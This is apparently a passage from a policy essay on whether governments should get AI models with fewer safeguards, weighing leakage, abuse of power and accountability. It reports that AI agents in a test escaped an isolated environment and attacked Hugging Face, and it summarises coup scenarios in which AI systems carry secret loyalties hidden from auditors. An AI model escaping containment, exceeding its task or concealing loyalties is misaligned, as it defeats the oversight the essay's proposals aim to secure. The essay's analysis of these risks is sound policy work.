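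The institute noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July and contained the activity within about an hour. It had named some systems as off limits, but had not told the agents exactly how they could use the internet. The activity seems to have caused little harm. But the institute is a specialist government body and was running a planned test. A ministry or police force with less experience might take longer to notice a problem.

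As Kelley noted, GPT-5.6 became available to US agencies only weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. That was reasonable if the business product kept the safeguards that the test had left out.

### Guarded networks, revocation and open models

Supporters of government access can reply that classified networks are better guarded than most companies. Governments usually keep these networks separate from the internet and vet their users. The Mythos group could hardly have got into one by guessing. An agent on such a network that went beyond its task would also have more trouble reaching a company like Hugging Face.

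This is a good reason to prefer a classified network to an ordinary office for dangerous work, but it doesn't make a leak unlikely enough to ignore. The NSA was presumably among the best guarded organisations in the world, and it still lost its tools. OpenAI's test environment was also supposed to be isolated, but a server that supplied software provided a way out. Classified networks also need software from outside, so an agency should have testers attack that route before it runs a permissive model there.

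Another reply is that a company can revoke hosted access. This answers much of the worry about stolen logins and is a strong reason to keep the weights with the company. But someone has to notice the theft first, and revoking access doesn't recover exploits the thief has already made. Even a developer can have trouble finding all its own models. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI reported that it had shut down the research prototype's family of models by 23 July, then found another version and shut it down on 29 July.

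The last reply is that open models will soon make a leak matter less. OpenAI expects many other models, including open ones, to match the abilities that its agents showed in July. If open models are six to nine months behind, stealing the best closed model gives a thief a lead of about that length. The total danger won't shrink, because more people will have dangerous models, but the leak will account for less of it.

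A lead of several months is still long enough to do serious harm. WannaCry struck 28 days after the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue, and by then Microsoft's patch had been available for almost two months.

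## The argument from abuse of power

Another objection is that the state should be the last user to get a model with fewer safeguards, because its misuse of the model would matter most. This objection would apply even if no government model ever leaked. Toh (2026) makes a related point in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, written for the Brennan Center, an American law and policy institute. Toh argues that safeguards have to cover risky uses of advanced models "behind closed doors" as well as public releases.

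### Force, records and people who refuse

States hold force and information that no private user has. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) list powers that AI agents working for a government might have, including starting legal proceedings, reading tax and intelligence files, breaking into protected computers, deciding who receives benefits and steering military drones. The police can arrest a criminal who misuses a model, but someone harmed by police misuse has to rely on another part of the same state.

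The claim that the state is the most dangerous user is most convincing for harms that depend on official power, such as persecuting opponents or staying in office illegally. It doesn't hold in every field, because a private group that built a biological weapon with a model's help could kill a great many people without any official power.

Leaders who wanted to do such things have always needed help, and some of the people they asked refused. In October 1973 President Nixon ordered his attorney general to dismiss the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. The attorney general resigned instead, and his deputy also refused. The next official in line carried out the order, but the public outcry helped to end Nixon's presidency. In December 2024 President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to the parliament. Within hours, enough members got inside to vote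 against it, which South Korea's Constitutional Court later partly credited to soldiers and police who had carried out their orders half-heartedly.

Refusal is an unreliable check, since many officials have obeyed terrible orders, but it works better when more people are needed to carry out an order. If each person has an independent 5% chance of refusing, the chance that at least one refuses is 99% when an order requires 100 people and 23% when it requires five. These numbers only illustrate the direction of the effect, because real people influence each other and a leader can pick loyal staff.

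A model that never refuses can therefore weaken the check without fully replacing anyone. One willing analyst using it might do work that once took a department, so the colleagues who would have objected or told a journalist would never hear about it. Amodei made a similar point about soldiers when he wrote that autonomous weapons, without proper oversight, can't match the "critical judgment" of trained troops.

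### From obedient models to coups

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, takes this reasoning to its extreme in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). The paper examines how a small group, or even one person, could use AI to seize control of a country, including an established democracy, and identifies three risk factors.

The most obvious danger is open loyalty to a leader. A head of state could replace soldiers and civil servants with AI systems that obey no one else. Nobody would have to design these systems for a coup. In one of Forethought's scenarios, the army trains its robots to follow both the law and the commander-in-chief, but rushes to deploy them without settling which comes first when the two conflict.

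AI systems could also be built with secret loyalties. Forethought thinks the most likely culprit is an executive of a leading AI company, who could tell the company's AI workers to build one into the next model. That model could then pass it on to its successors, and eventually to systems that an army buys.

Exclusive access to powerful capabilities is the risk factor most relevant to the question of government models. If many groups have the same capabilities, they can keep each other in check. A group with sole access could use a model to break into an army's systems, plan a takeover, run propaganda or search a constitution for loopholes. It could also ask the model how to get loyal systems deployed, or how to hide a system's loyalty from auditors, which would make the other two risk factors worse.

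Safeguards matter here because a model that refuses to help with a coup is of little use to the plotters, even if only a few people have access to it. Forethought points out that many employees of AI companies can already use helpful-only models. It expects companies to restrict that access as models become more dangerous, but doubts that the restrictions would apply to everyone. A chief executive could demand an exemption to work faster, and a president could demand one on national security grounds.

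Its recommendations to companies follow from this:

- Write rules against helping with coups into the documents that set a model's behaviour and into government contracts.
- Have several independent groups test whether models keep to those rules, and audit models for hidden loyalties.
- Allow access to models without guardrails only through a system that logs every use or needs several people's permission, or avoid training such models at all. These controls should bind senior executives too.
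- Share powerful capabilities with several independent parties, such as auditors, safety institutes and legislators from all the main parties.

Forethought wants governments to require these measures when they buy AI, and to bar officials from using it for partisan ends. It also wants governments to buy military systems from several suppliers, prevent any one person from commanding enough of them to stage a coup, and avoid merging the leading AI projects into one unless other risks make that necessary.

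None of this rules out a less restricted government model. By Forethought's reasoning, a permissive model that several agencies use while auditors monitor it is much safer than one that only a president's office can use. But where the company can't see an agency's prompts, as with Claude Gov, logs help only if someone independent inside the government reads them.

Forethought also hoped that contracts would be hard for a leader to undo, because a government can't rewrite a supplier's terms on its own. The Anthropic dispute showed that this protection is limited, since the Department of War signed broader terms with other companies.

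The report describes AI that outperforms top human experts at strategy, weapons design and hacking, and that can control robots in place of soldiers. No AI like that existed when Forethought published the report in April 2025. Its scenarios are illustrations and don't establish how likely a coup is.

A year later, the release of Mythos Preview led some commentators to expect part of the danger sooner. Forethought had imagined a plotter breaking into many autonomous weapons at once, which requires an army that already depends on them. With a model that can find and exploit flaws by itself, a few people could instead disable communications or other important systems at a decisive moment, perhaps during a disputed election. They wouldn't need overwhelming force, so a conspiracy could succeed with fewer people.

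The same commentators credited Anthropic for giving defenders access first, but worried that one company had decided which infrastructure mattered and who could be trusted with the model. On this view, the urgent problem is control over access, whether a company or a government has it. Mythos is good evidence that the hacking part of Forethought's argument is no longer a remote possibility, but much weaker evidence about whether troops, courts and voters would go along with whoever did the hacking.

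### Records that agencies can buy

A government can carry out mass surveillance without a coup and, in the United States, may not even have to break the law. In 2018 the Supreme Court ruled in *Carpenter v. United States* that police generally need a warrant to get a long record of a person's movements from a phone company. But agencies can buy similar records from data brokers, which collect and sell personal information, often from phone apps and advertising. Techdirt's *FBI Tells Senate It’s Still Bypassing 4th Amendment By Purchasing Location Data* (2026) reports that the FBI was still buying such records in March 2026.

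The intelligence agencies' own advisers identified this problem in a report to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which coordinates America's 18 intelligence agencies (ODNI, 2022). They compared the legal protection for one person's location with the open sale of the same information on millions of Americans. The agencies' rules treated the purchased records as public information because anyone could buy them. The advisers thought this no longer made sense, since the records could be as revealing as those that agencies once obtained only by investigating a particular person. Sellers often remove names, but buyers can often identify people by combining different sets of records.

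The agencies didn't fully know what they had bought. Earlier attempts to list it from purchasing records had failed, so the advisers' first recommendation was to catalogue it properly. It is also unclear what police buy. In November 2026, Sherman's *Where Is Federal Law Enforcement’s Data-Buying Transparency?* was still calling on Congress to make federal police disclose what they buy and how they use it. Some of what is known comes from leaks, such as a document obtained by the news site 404 Media and described on Techdirt's *locate x* page. It lists tools available across the US immigration enforcement agency, including phone location data and facial recognition.

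Amodei objects that an agency with a capable model can combine such records into "a comprehensive picture of any person's life", automatically and for huge numbers of people, even though movements, web browsing and personal associations may each reveal little. If an analyst needs one working day to build a profile by hand, a thousand analysts would take about 1,200 years to cover 300 million people. That limit was never written into law, but it has protected most citizens from close attention, and a model that does the same work in minutes removes it.

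US intelligence officials have accepted much of this reasoning. ODNI (2024) acknowledged that plentiful data and better analytical tools can together raise serious concerns about privacy and civil liberties, even when each piece of data seems harmless. Patel (2026), in *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole*, applies the point to the military, which has access to commercial language models and could use these powerful tools against Americans. Forethought adds that governments often have legal powers they rarely use because they lack staff. With cheap AI labour, a leader could enforce minor laws against every known opponent while ignoring the same offences by supporters.

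There are serious arguments for letting agencies buy the data. It has intelligence value, and foreign governments can buy it too, so banning only American agencies from buying it would leave Americans exposed to foreign spies. Banning the sale itself would protect Americans from both foreign spies and their own agencies, but the agencies would lose a useful source.

Refusal training offers only limited protection against surveillance. Matching two tables of records is ordinary office work, and a request for one such step may contain nothing that would trigger a refusal. A contract can forbid the whole project, as OpenAI's clause on purchased data does, but a filter that checks single requests could easily miss it. An agency can also run an open model with its refusals removed. The risk of surveillance is therefore a strong argument for rules about data and for logs that cover a whole project,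 but a weaker one for making a government's model refuse more often.

### How officials have misused lawful access

Officials have misused powerful search tools before, for both personal and official reasons. In September 2013 the NSA's inspector general told a senator of 12 confirmed cases since 2003 in which people had deliberately misused the agency's surveillance systems. Several had looked up partners or former partners. One man searched for six email addresses belonging to an American ex-girlfriend on his first day with access, and an audit caught him four days later. Another employee spied on foreign women's phone calls for about five years before one of them became suspicious.

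Twelve cases in a decade is a small number for such a large agency, but it includes only the cases that investigators confirmed, and some came to light only because the culprit confessed.

The FBI's record is worse. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act allowed the government to collect the messages of foreigners abroad, including those they exchanged with Americans, without individual warrants. The FBI could search these messages for an American's name if it had a good enough reason. In an opinion released in May 2023, the court that supervises the programme reported more than 278,000 improper FBI searches. One batch covered 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign, of whom only eight had enough connection to foreign influence to justify a search. Another covered 133 people arrested around the time of the 2020 protests over the police killing of George Floyd.

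Many of these 278,000 searches came from agents misunderstanding the rules rather than deliberately abusing their access. They are still worrying, because a large organisation with lawful access could easily search for thousands of people without a valid reason, and did. A language model could make such searches even easier.

The FBI's later record suggests that software can restore some of the difficulty. The FBI kept its legal powers, but in 2021 it stopped including this foreign intelligence data in agents' searches by default, so agents had to choose to search it. It also began to require a lawyer's approval for large batches of searches. Official counts of its searches for Americans fell from about 3 million in the year to November 2021 to about 119,000 in the following year. A single hacking investigation accounted for about 1.9 million of the earlier searches, but even without those,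 the number fell by almost 90%.

### A model that refuses illegal orders

O'Keefe and colleagues want to build a stronger version of that obstacle into the model. Their law-following AI would refuse illegal orders and would also refuse to use illegal means to carry out lawful ones. They call the alternative an "AI henchman", which breaks the law whenever it expects its boss to get away with it. In a shorter article, *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) add that governments should verify that an agent follows the law before they give it official power.

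Their case is strongest for governments because the usual punishments work badly there. Officials often have immunity from lawsuits, or their employer pays the damages. The threat of prison can still deter a human official, but not a model. O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a prison warden who forges a doctor's note to deny a prisoner medicine. The prisoner, whose eyesight is permanently damaged, can sue the warden. If an AI system running the prison did the same, the prisoner might have nobody to sue, since the software isn't a legal person, the state may be immune and the staff didn't know the note was false.

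The proposal also avoids some of the problems with company policies, because its limits come from laws that legislatures passed rather than rules that a business set. In principle, a government that asks for "any lawful use" has no reason to object, since both standards permit the same uses. But under "any lawful use", officials decide whether their own use is legal, while a law-following model makes its own assessment and can refuse.

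That judgement is the hard part. The model could interpret the law itself, but it might reach an eccentric conclusion and act on it everywhere it is used at once. O'Keefe and colleagues find it more appealing for the model to predict what a court would decide. But many rules that bind a government never come before a court, so the model would have little to base a prediction on. In the United States, the president can also issue legal interpretations that bind the executive branch. If the model accepts those interpretations, a president can remove the safeguard by issuing one, but if it rejects them, it overrules an elected president on a question that no judge has decided.

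Under a narrower rule, the model would refuse only when an order is illegal on every reasonable reading. In doubtful cases, it would record the order and ask a human lawyer. The table shows how that rule would apply to several orders.

| Order | Likely response | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Find a former partner's messages | Refuse | The analyst can invent an official reason |
| Search foreign intelligence data for 19,000 campaign donors | Ask for a justification and a lawyer's approval | The lawyer may misunderstand the rules too |
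| Profile a city's residents from purchased records | Probably comply | The law may allow it |
| Stop a parliament from voting to end martial law | Refuse if the constitution protects the vote | The leader can describe the task as crowd control |
| Attack a target that may be civilian | Ask a commander | There may be no time to ask |

South Korea's emergency would have been a fairly easy case for a model. The constitution lets the president declare martial law but requires him to lift it if a majority of parliament demands it. A model could have accepted the declaration and still refused to keep members out of the chamber. American law would make the judgment harder, because the Insurrection Act gives the president wide discretion to use troops at home, and a model might find few orders under it that were clearly illegal.

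In an emergency, the model may also have only the information given to it by the person issuing the order, and courts may contradict each other or be unable to meet. Forethought warns that a leader could use AI to write legal justifications designed to persuade the military's models. A clever argument can fool some human officers too, but copies of one model would probably all respond to it the same way, so a justification that worked on one could work on the whole force.

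The same uniformity would give judges too much power. If every government model followed the latest ruling, a single district judge could change how all of them behaved. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that three judges, chosen at random from around the country, should hear such disputes first.

Like "any lawful use", law-following AI gives no protection against a bad law. *Blind Refusal* (2026) is about models that refuse to help users evade, in the words of its subtitle, "unjust, absurd, and illegitimate rules". The paper therefore points to a danger in training models to respect rules in general, because a government that had seized power could issue decrees and its models could faithfully enforce them.

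Testing is at an early stage. *EU-Agent-Bench* (Lichkovski, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tests whether AI agents break European law while carrying out innocent requests, for example by mishandling personal data. That is useful for ordinary government work, but a test for abuse of power would also need users who deliberately give illegal orders, lie about the facts and produce official-looking legal opinions.

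### Elections, company vetoes and the cost of refusing

Governments have serious replies to this argument. One is the Department of War's reply to Anthropic, that an elected government answers to voters and courts while an AI company doesn't. Amodei accepts that the Department of War, not private companies, makes military decisions. The UnPopulist's *Trump Wants to Destroy Anthropic Because It Is Doing Congress’ Job*, though sympathetic to Anthropic, calls contract terms a flawed way to restrain a government and notes that both Anthropic and OpenAI have expressed unease about using them this way.

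This reply works well against a company that wants to decide which wars a country fights. It works less well for secret surveillance, because voters can't punish what they don't know about, and a person who never learns of a search can't challenge it in court. It doesn't apply to a government that uses the model to avoid elections. A constitution already limits what an elected leader may do, and a model that refuses to help break it doesn't take power from voters.

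A company's veto is also unaccountable power. Forethought lists the heads of AI companies among the people most likely to stage a coup, alongside heads of state and military officers. A company that can make a model refuse a president can probably also make it favour the company. Replacing the state's discretion with a chief executive's would therefore just move the danger from the state to the company. This is a good reason to base refusals on published law, let outsiders test them before deployment and give the company no secret way to change them later. Removing refusals wouldn't solve the problem, because a model without them would obey a corrupt executive as readily as a corrupt minister.

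Refusals can also get people killed. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, describe an autonomous weapon that wrongly refuses to attack a lawful target while allied soldiers are depending on it. Such mistakes are likely because the law of war requires commanders to weigh expected civilian harm against military advantage, and there is no formula for doing so. A model trained to avoid every possible crime would sometimes fail to defend people it was supposed to protect.

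But refusals do more harm in some situations than in others. An analyst who has to wait a day for a lawyer before searching the records of 19,000 donors loses very little, while a soldier under fire may not have a minute to wait. Officials can usually safely delay the orders that would be most useful to an aspiring dictator, such as watching opponents, arresting legislators or sending troops against a crowd at home. Forethought tentatively suggests that fully autonomous weapons should never fire on a country's own citizens, even during an uprising, and that human soldiers should deal with uprisings instead. Under that rule, an army could have a model that rarely refuses on a foreign battlefield, but a leader who wanted to use force at home would still have to persuade soldiers to do it.

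## Accountability: who could check a government's use

Even a model trained to refuse illegal orders will sometimes carry one out. Someone other than the official who gave the order then has to be able to find out, which is much harder on a classified network.

### What outsiders stop seeing

When a member of the public misuses a hosted model, the company can detect the misuse, close the account and publish what it found. It can do little of this on a classified network. Anthropic can't see the military's prompts, so it can't detect misuse in them. OpenAI says its filters keep running, but its staff with security clearances can't publish the classified information they see. People affected by an operation rarely learn that a model was involved.

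DefenseScoop (2026) reported in May that eight companies, including Google, Microsoft and SpaceX, had agreed to supply AI for the Pentagon's classified networks.

Some of the government's testing is also secret. In August, Tucker (2026) reported in *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* that many details of a new process for advanced models were confidential. Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute objects that the public can't judge the quality of tests it can't see. Officials have good reason to hide a result that attackers could use to break into a power grid, but that reason hardly applies to a general list of the dangers they test for.

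The public sometimes learns about a government's use of a model from an unrelated dispute. Akram-Boshar (2026), in *Trump Admin Admits to Using Grok to Bomb Iran In Federal Lawsuit*, reports that the government acknowledged using Grok, the model from Elon Musk's xAI, in strikes on Iran. It did so while defending one of Musk's data centres in court.

### The lawsuit over the contracts

The Intercept, an American news site, sued for the military's AI contracts under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal records. Its article *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) describes more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted, on deals with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The companies agreed to advise the Pentagon on AI strategy and forecast the risks of their own future models. In return, they could receive briefings on military missions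 and threats.

The pages reveal much less about supervision. The government blacked out the entire "System Oversight" section of OpenAI's amended contract of 27 February. The Google and xAI documents contain no such section, but those companies' contracts for classified networks, which the government had not yet released, might have one.

Another document defined "OpenAI Mission Models" as models for national security with "minimal refusal rates", which sounds like a permissive variant. According to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026), a government lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed contract, withdrew the confirmation hours later, and then said it was not the final version. OpenAI says it rejected the phrase and hasn't agreed to supply a model on those terms. The department says no active contract with the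 company contains the phrase.

They may well be right. But when the article appeared in September, the government had not released the correct version and had blacked out the text under the same heading in the February contract, so only the parties to the contract could check.

A second lawsuit concerns use rather than contract terms. Democracy Defenders Fund is suing on behalf of The War Horse, a news organisation, to learn how senior military officials use generative AI, according to the group's *DDF Sues Department of Defense Over Failure to Disclose Senior Leadership's Records* (2026).

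### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, an American strike hit a primary school in Minab. A UN fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, 123 of them children. The US military was choosing targets with the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines intelligence and helps plan strikes. Claude was built into Maven, according to The Decoder.

The site had once been an Iranian naval facility. The Decoder relays a Los Angeles Times report that an intelligence analyst flagged changes there in 2019, but that nobody involved in the strike saw the analyst's note. Military records still listed the school as a Revolutionary Guard site, and Maven included it among the recommended targets, according to a Bloomberg investigation summarised in EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The investigation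 also reported that some staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much, and that specialists in civilian harm, whose team had lost staff, never assessed the site.

Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* emphasizes human responsibility instead. Former military leaders told Semafor that the compound would have been a "deliberate target", which people select in advance from intelligence and satellite images. The two accounts are compatible, since software using a wrong record will recommend a wrong target, and people are responsible for correcting the record.

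Neither account establishes what Claude did. It may have summarised documents, helped to rank sites or had nothing to do with this target. In *Anthropic CEO doesn't know if Claude hit Iran school*, Stan (2026) reports that Amodei did not know either, but said the use did not violate Anthropic's policies because a human makes the final decision. But Anthropic has to take the military's word that a human made the final decision in any particular strike.

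The Pentagon has investigated the strike but has not released its findings. Members of Congress demanded them in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). In October, Representative Jason Crow asked for a release date, and Bloomberg reported that senior officials planned to wait until after the midterm elections on 3 November. The findings were still secret as of 26 November (O'Connor, 2026, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*).

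Stricter refusal training would probably not have saved the school, because assessing a supposed military base is a task the armed forces want such a system to do. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is whether "anyone checks the answer afterwards". To check it, an investigator needs to know what information the model received, what it produced and what the staff did with the output.

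### The European exemption

The EU's AI Act does not fill this gap. Article 2(3) exempts AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, even if a private contractor runs them. But according to the act's preamble, an army's system comes under the act if it is also used for policing, even temporarily.

The act does cover police forces and border agencies and treats many of their uses as high-risk. But it lets them register the systems involved in a part of the EU database that the public can't read. If a European intelligence agency used a permissive model only for national security, any oversight would have to come from its own country's law.

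### Checks before a model is used

To get a search warrant, an official must first persuade a judge. The US court that hears foreign intelligence cases turned down only 11 of about 34,000 applications between 1979 and 2012. That figure understates its scrutiny, since the court reported that about a quarter of applications over three months in 2013 changed substantially during its review. A more serious weakness is that the court usually hears only the government's side. In 2020 the Justice Department's inspector general checked 25 FBI applications against their supporting files and found apparent errors or unsupported facts in all of them.

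A warrant suits a search of one person's messages. It helps less when an agency buys records that need no warrant or uses a model for thousands of small tasks.

Under split custody, switching on a permissive version of a model could require two organisations that each hold a code to act together. American nuclear missile crews follow a similar two-person rule. It guards against a rogue officer but not against an unlawful order from the president, because both officers answer to him. The Clipper chip's two key holders had the same weakness, since both were federal agencies under the president. One code holder should therefore be outside the executive, such as a court or an officer of parliament.

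The Vulnerabilities Equities Process, in which American officials decide whether to disclose software flaws, shows how a committee can supervise a dangerous capability in secret. Its first public count listed 39 flaws disclosed in 2023, but not how many the government withheld. The process has also had a gap, because the FBI did not submit the method that opened the San Bernardino iPhone for review, explaining that it had bought the use of a tool without the rights to the technical details. A similar committee for AI would need authority over models that agencies rent as well as those they own.

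Expiry dates force someone to decide again. Congress repeatedly renewed the law that the NSA used to collect most Americans' phone records, until Edward Snowden exposed the programme in 2013. When the law next came up for renewal, in 2015, Congress ended the bulk collection. The deadline was useful because legislators by then knew how the law was being used. NSPM-11, the president's June 2026 memorandum, limits its exceptions to a year but sends the reports on them to the president's own advisers. A company can switch off a model it hosts on the agreed date, but if the model runs on a government's own machines, the deadline depends on the government keeping its legal commitment.

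### Checks during and after use

Company staff with security clearances could notice misuse as it happens. OpenAI says its agreement keeps cleared safety researchers "in the loop" and that it could end the contract if the government broke the terms. Its engineers may also work inside military commands, according to documents The Intercept obtained. These engineers would be close enough to see problems, but part of their job is to help the command use the model, and the government can withdraw their clearances.

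Phone companies set a discouraging precedent. AT&T helped the NSA copy internet traffic, and the public learned details in 2006 from Mark Klein, a retired AT&T technician. Two years later Congress gave the companies that had cooperated immunity from lawsuits.

Officials object to any company checks, telling Axios that the military can't litigate individual uses with a supplier before or after the fact (*Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma*, 2026). A review afterwards would avoid the delay that advance approval could cause in an urgent operation.

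That review needs a log that nobody can quietly rewrite. In a tamper-evident log, the computer calculates a short fingerprint, or hash, from each new entry and the previous fingerprint:

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, entryₙ)

Changing an entry in the agency's log of prompts changes that entry's fingerprint and every later one. If an outside body receives the latest fingerprint each day, the agency can't alter an earlier day's record without causing a mismatch. The outside body can't read the prompts from the fingerprint, so sharing it reveals no secrets.

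Public logs built on the same idea record the certificates that prove a website's identity. In 2015 these logs helped Google discover that the security company Symantec had issued certificates for Google's domain without permission. The logs work because outsiders read them. But a log can't show activity that bypasses it, the way the intruders at Vodafone Greece bypassed the system for entering warrants. The model therefore shouldn't run when logging fails, and an agency shouldn't be able to start a second copy without logging.

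In the United States, inspectors general are the obvious people to read such logs. They work inside agencies but can demand documents, and they report to both Congress and the agency's head. An inspector general exposed the errors in the FBI's applications. But in January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general at once, including the one for the Defense Department. A judge later ruled the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors.

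Legislative committees are more independent of the executive and can withhold money. When the Senate Intelligence Committee investigated the CIA's torture of prisoners, its staff worked through about six million pages. But the public summary took more than five years, and the CIA searched computers that the staff were using.

Congress has done little on military AI, and Axios reported that it was far from passing safeguards. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation wants Congress to require a "five-second rule", so that people supervising AI weapons have at least a few seconds to think. That might be long enough to catch an obvious mistake, but nobody could find a seven-year-old note about a school in that time.

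### Five designs compared

A government could combine these checks with several kinds of access. In the table, "one model for all" means the public version, with its usual safeguards.

| Design | Capability gained | Leakage | Abuse | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model for all | None beyond the public's | No special version to steal | Refusals stop some misuse, but ordinary data work gets through | The company monitors it like any other account |
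| Permission only | Little where the model refuses, a lot where it already complies | No special version to steal | The law is the only limit on use | Weak if the company can't see the prompts |
| Permissive variant, company monitoring | High | The company can cancel stolen logins, but its staff may see state secrets | The company may notice misuse but can't judge legal authority | The company answers to its owners and needs the customer's goodwill |
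| Permissive variant, independent public monitor | High | The logs become another target, as do any weights on government machines | Hardest to hide | Strongest, if the monitor can stop the use and report it |
| Unmonitored variant on government machines | High, and no supplier can interrupt it | Highest, because nobody can recall stolen weights | Easiest to hide | Only what the agency does itself |

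Permission alone gives a surveillance unit almost everything it needs, because models rarely refuse to match two lists of names. It does little for a cyber unit, because in OpenAI's tests the ordinary model refused nearly all advanced attacks even with its filters off.

The contract is also a weak way to enforce the remaining limits. The Federation of American Scientists' *What exactly does "all lawful use" of AI mean?* (2026) argues that company red lines matter only if enforceable safeguards back them. A Lawfare article adds that the military deals are reportedly "other transaction" agreements, which fall outside the main federal purchasing rules, so the protections are whatever the two sides negotiated.

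A company that monitors a permissive variant can see patterns of use but may have no power to act on them. Alex Turner, a Google DeepMind researcher, complained that Google "can't veto usage" under its Pentagon deal. A contract could still require a company without a veto to report its concerns to an inspector general, which would also spare the company from deciding which military operations are legal.

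An independent public body could make those decisions with more authority. Britain has such a body, led by a senior judge called the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, which reviews warrants and inspects the intelligence agencies. In 2019 the commissioner called MI5's handling of some surveillance data "undoubtedly unlawful". MI5, the domestic security service, had known about the problem for years before reporting it. A monitor with its own copy of the logs would have depended less on MI5's honesty.

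Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, propose a broader scheme in which regulators decide who may use which AI systems. They sort systems into three tiers, for learning, exploration and frontier work. Each system gets four scores from 1 to 3, for its capability, its autonomy, the consequences of errors in its field, and its intended use and safety record. The highest score sets the tier, so one serious danger is enough to put a system in the top tier.

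Toh and Jain include defence among the top tier's uses. Users in that tier would be vetted organisations with recorded access, and the operator could limit, patch or withdraw the model. The proposal gives the state no general exemption, so an army would have to accept logging as a bank would. But the regulators would include national AI safety institutes, and the paper doesn't explain how an institute could cut off an army when both answer to the same government. Toh and Jain acknowledge that their scheme depends on institutions and concentrates capability in fewer hands.

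The arguments against having an outside monitor are weak. Armies reasonably want a model that no supplier can interrupt, and agencies want to keep their prompts secret. A public monitor with security clearance could read the logs on the same classified network after the model has been used, without threatening either aim. The monitor's copy of the logs would need protection, because a foreign spy could learn a great deal from it.

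### Six hard cases

A laboratory that assesses biological risk needs a model without its biology filters or refusals, but only for a few weeks, and it doesn't need to keep usable instructions for making a pathogen. Often it can test the model on harmless organisms instead. The developer should keep the weights and go on monitoring, and access should end on a fixed date. To replace the missing safeguards, the laboratory must use a sealed network and require two people to approve the most dangerous tests. OpenAI's agents escaped through a server that supplied software, so someone should test the laboratory's network by attacking it before the model arrives.

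A military cyber unit can use a model that writes exploits without refusing and doesn't require the consent of a system's owner. A commander's signed authorisation should replace that consent, and the log should link every attack to an authorisation. The model should keep any training that limits it to authorised targets. An inspector from outside the command should read the logs, and newly found software flaws should go through the vulnerabilities equities process. A public monitor suits this unit better than a company one, because the unit can reasonably refuse to let a supplier interrupt an operation.

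Police forces have a narrower claim to less restricted models. Investigators may need weaker filters to analyse malicious software or sort through violent evidence, but the limits on facial recognition and on predicting who will commit crimes should stay. To compensate for the weaker filters, police should record the warrant number for each search of private data, and the defence should receive the relevant logs before trial. Courts can then examine how the police used the model, provided they know it was used. American police forces used to sign agreements with the FBI to conceal devices that imitate phone masts, and prosecutors sometimes dropped cases to avoid explaining the devices. Contracts for less restricted models should ban such agreements.

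An immigration agency's caseworkers and its enforcement officers need different rules. Caseworkers may need a model with weaker filters to translate asylum claims, because the claims often describe torture. If they get one, a human should still decide each case, applicants should be told that a model contributed to their case and shown what it produced, and outside auditors should recheck a random sample. Officers who find and deport people should get a version that keeps the restrictions on tracking people, and they should need a warrant before using any model to build profiles from purchased data. Checks after the fact are not enough, because someone deported by mistake may be abroad before a court hears the complaint.

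A leader's office has the weakest claim to a less restricted model, even in an emergency. It mostly needs fast, accurate information, which the ordinary model can provide, and specialist agencies can do the dangerous work with their own versions. By default, the office's model should keep all its restrictions, and training it to follow the law matters more here than anywhere else. If a filter blocks something urgent, such as questions about a nerve agent during an attack, the office could get an exception for that subject alone. A court or parliamentary officer would have to approve the exception within hours, it should expire after a few days, and opposition leaders should hear about it at once. The log must be kept where the leader's staff can't reach it.

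An allied government could get a model with looser filters to defend its own networks, on the same terms as defenders in the supplier's country. It won't want American officials reading its prompts, so its own oversight body has to replace the company's monitoring. The supplier must judge whether that body is independent, and one useful sign is whether it has ever published a finding against its own government. A company that keeps the weights can end the arrangement if a new government dismantles the oversight. The US government might also withdraw the model for reasons unrelated to the ally's conduct, so the ally needs a guaranteed notice period in which to switch to another model.
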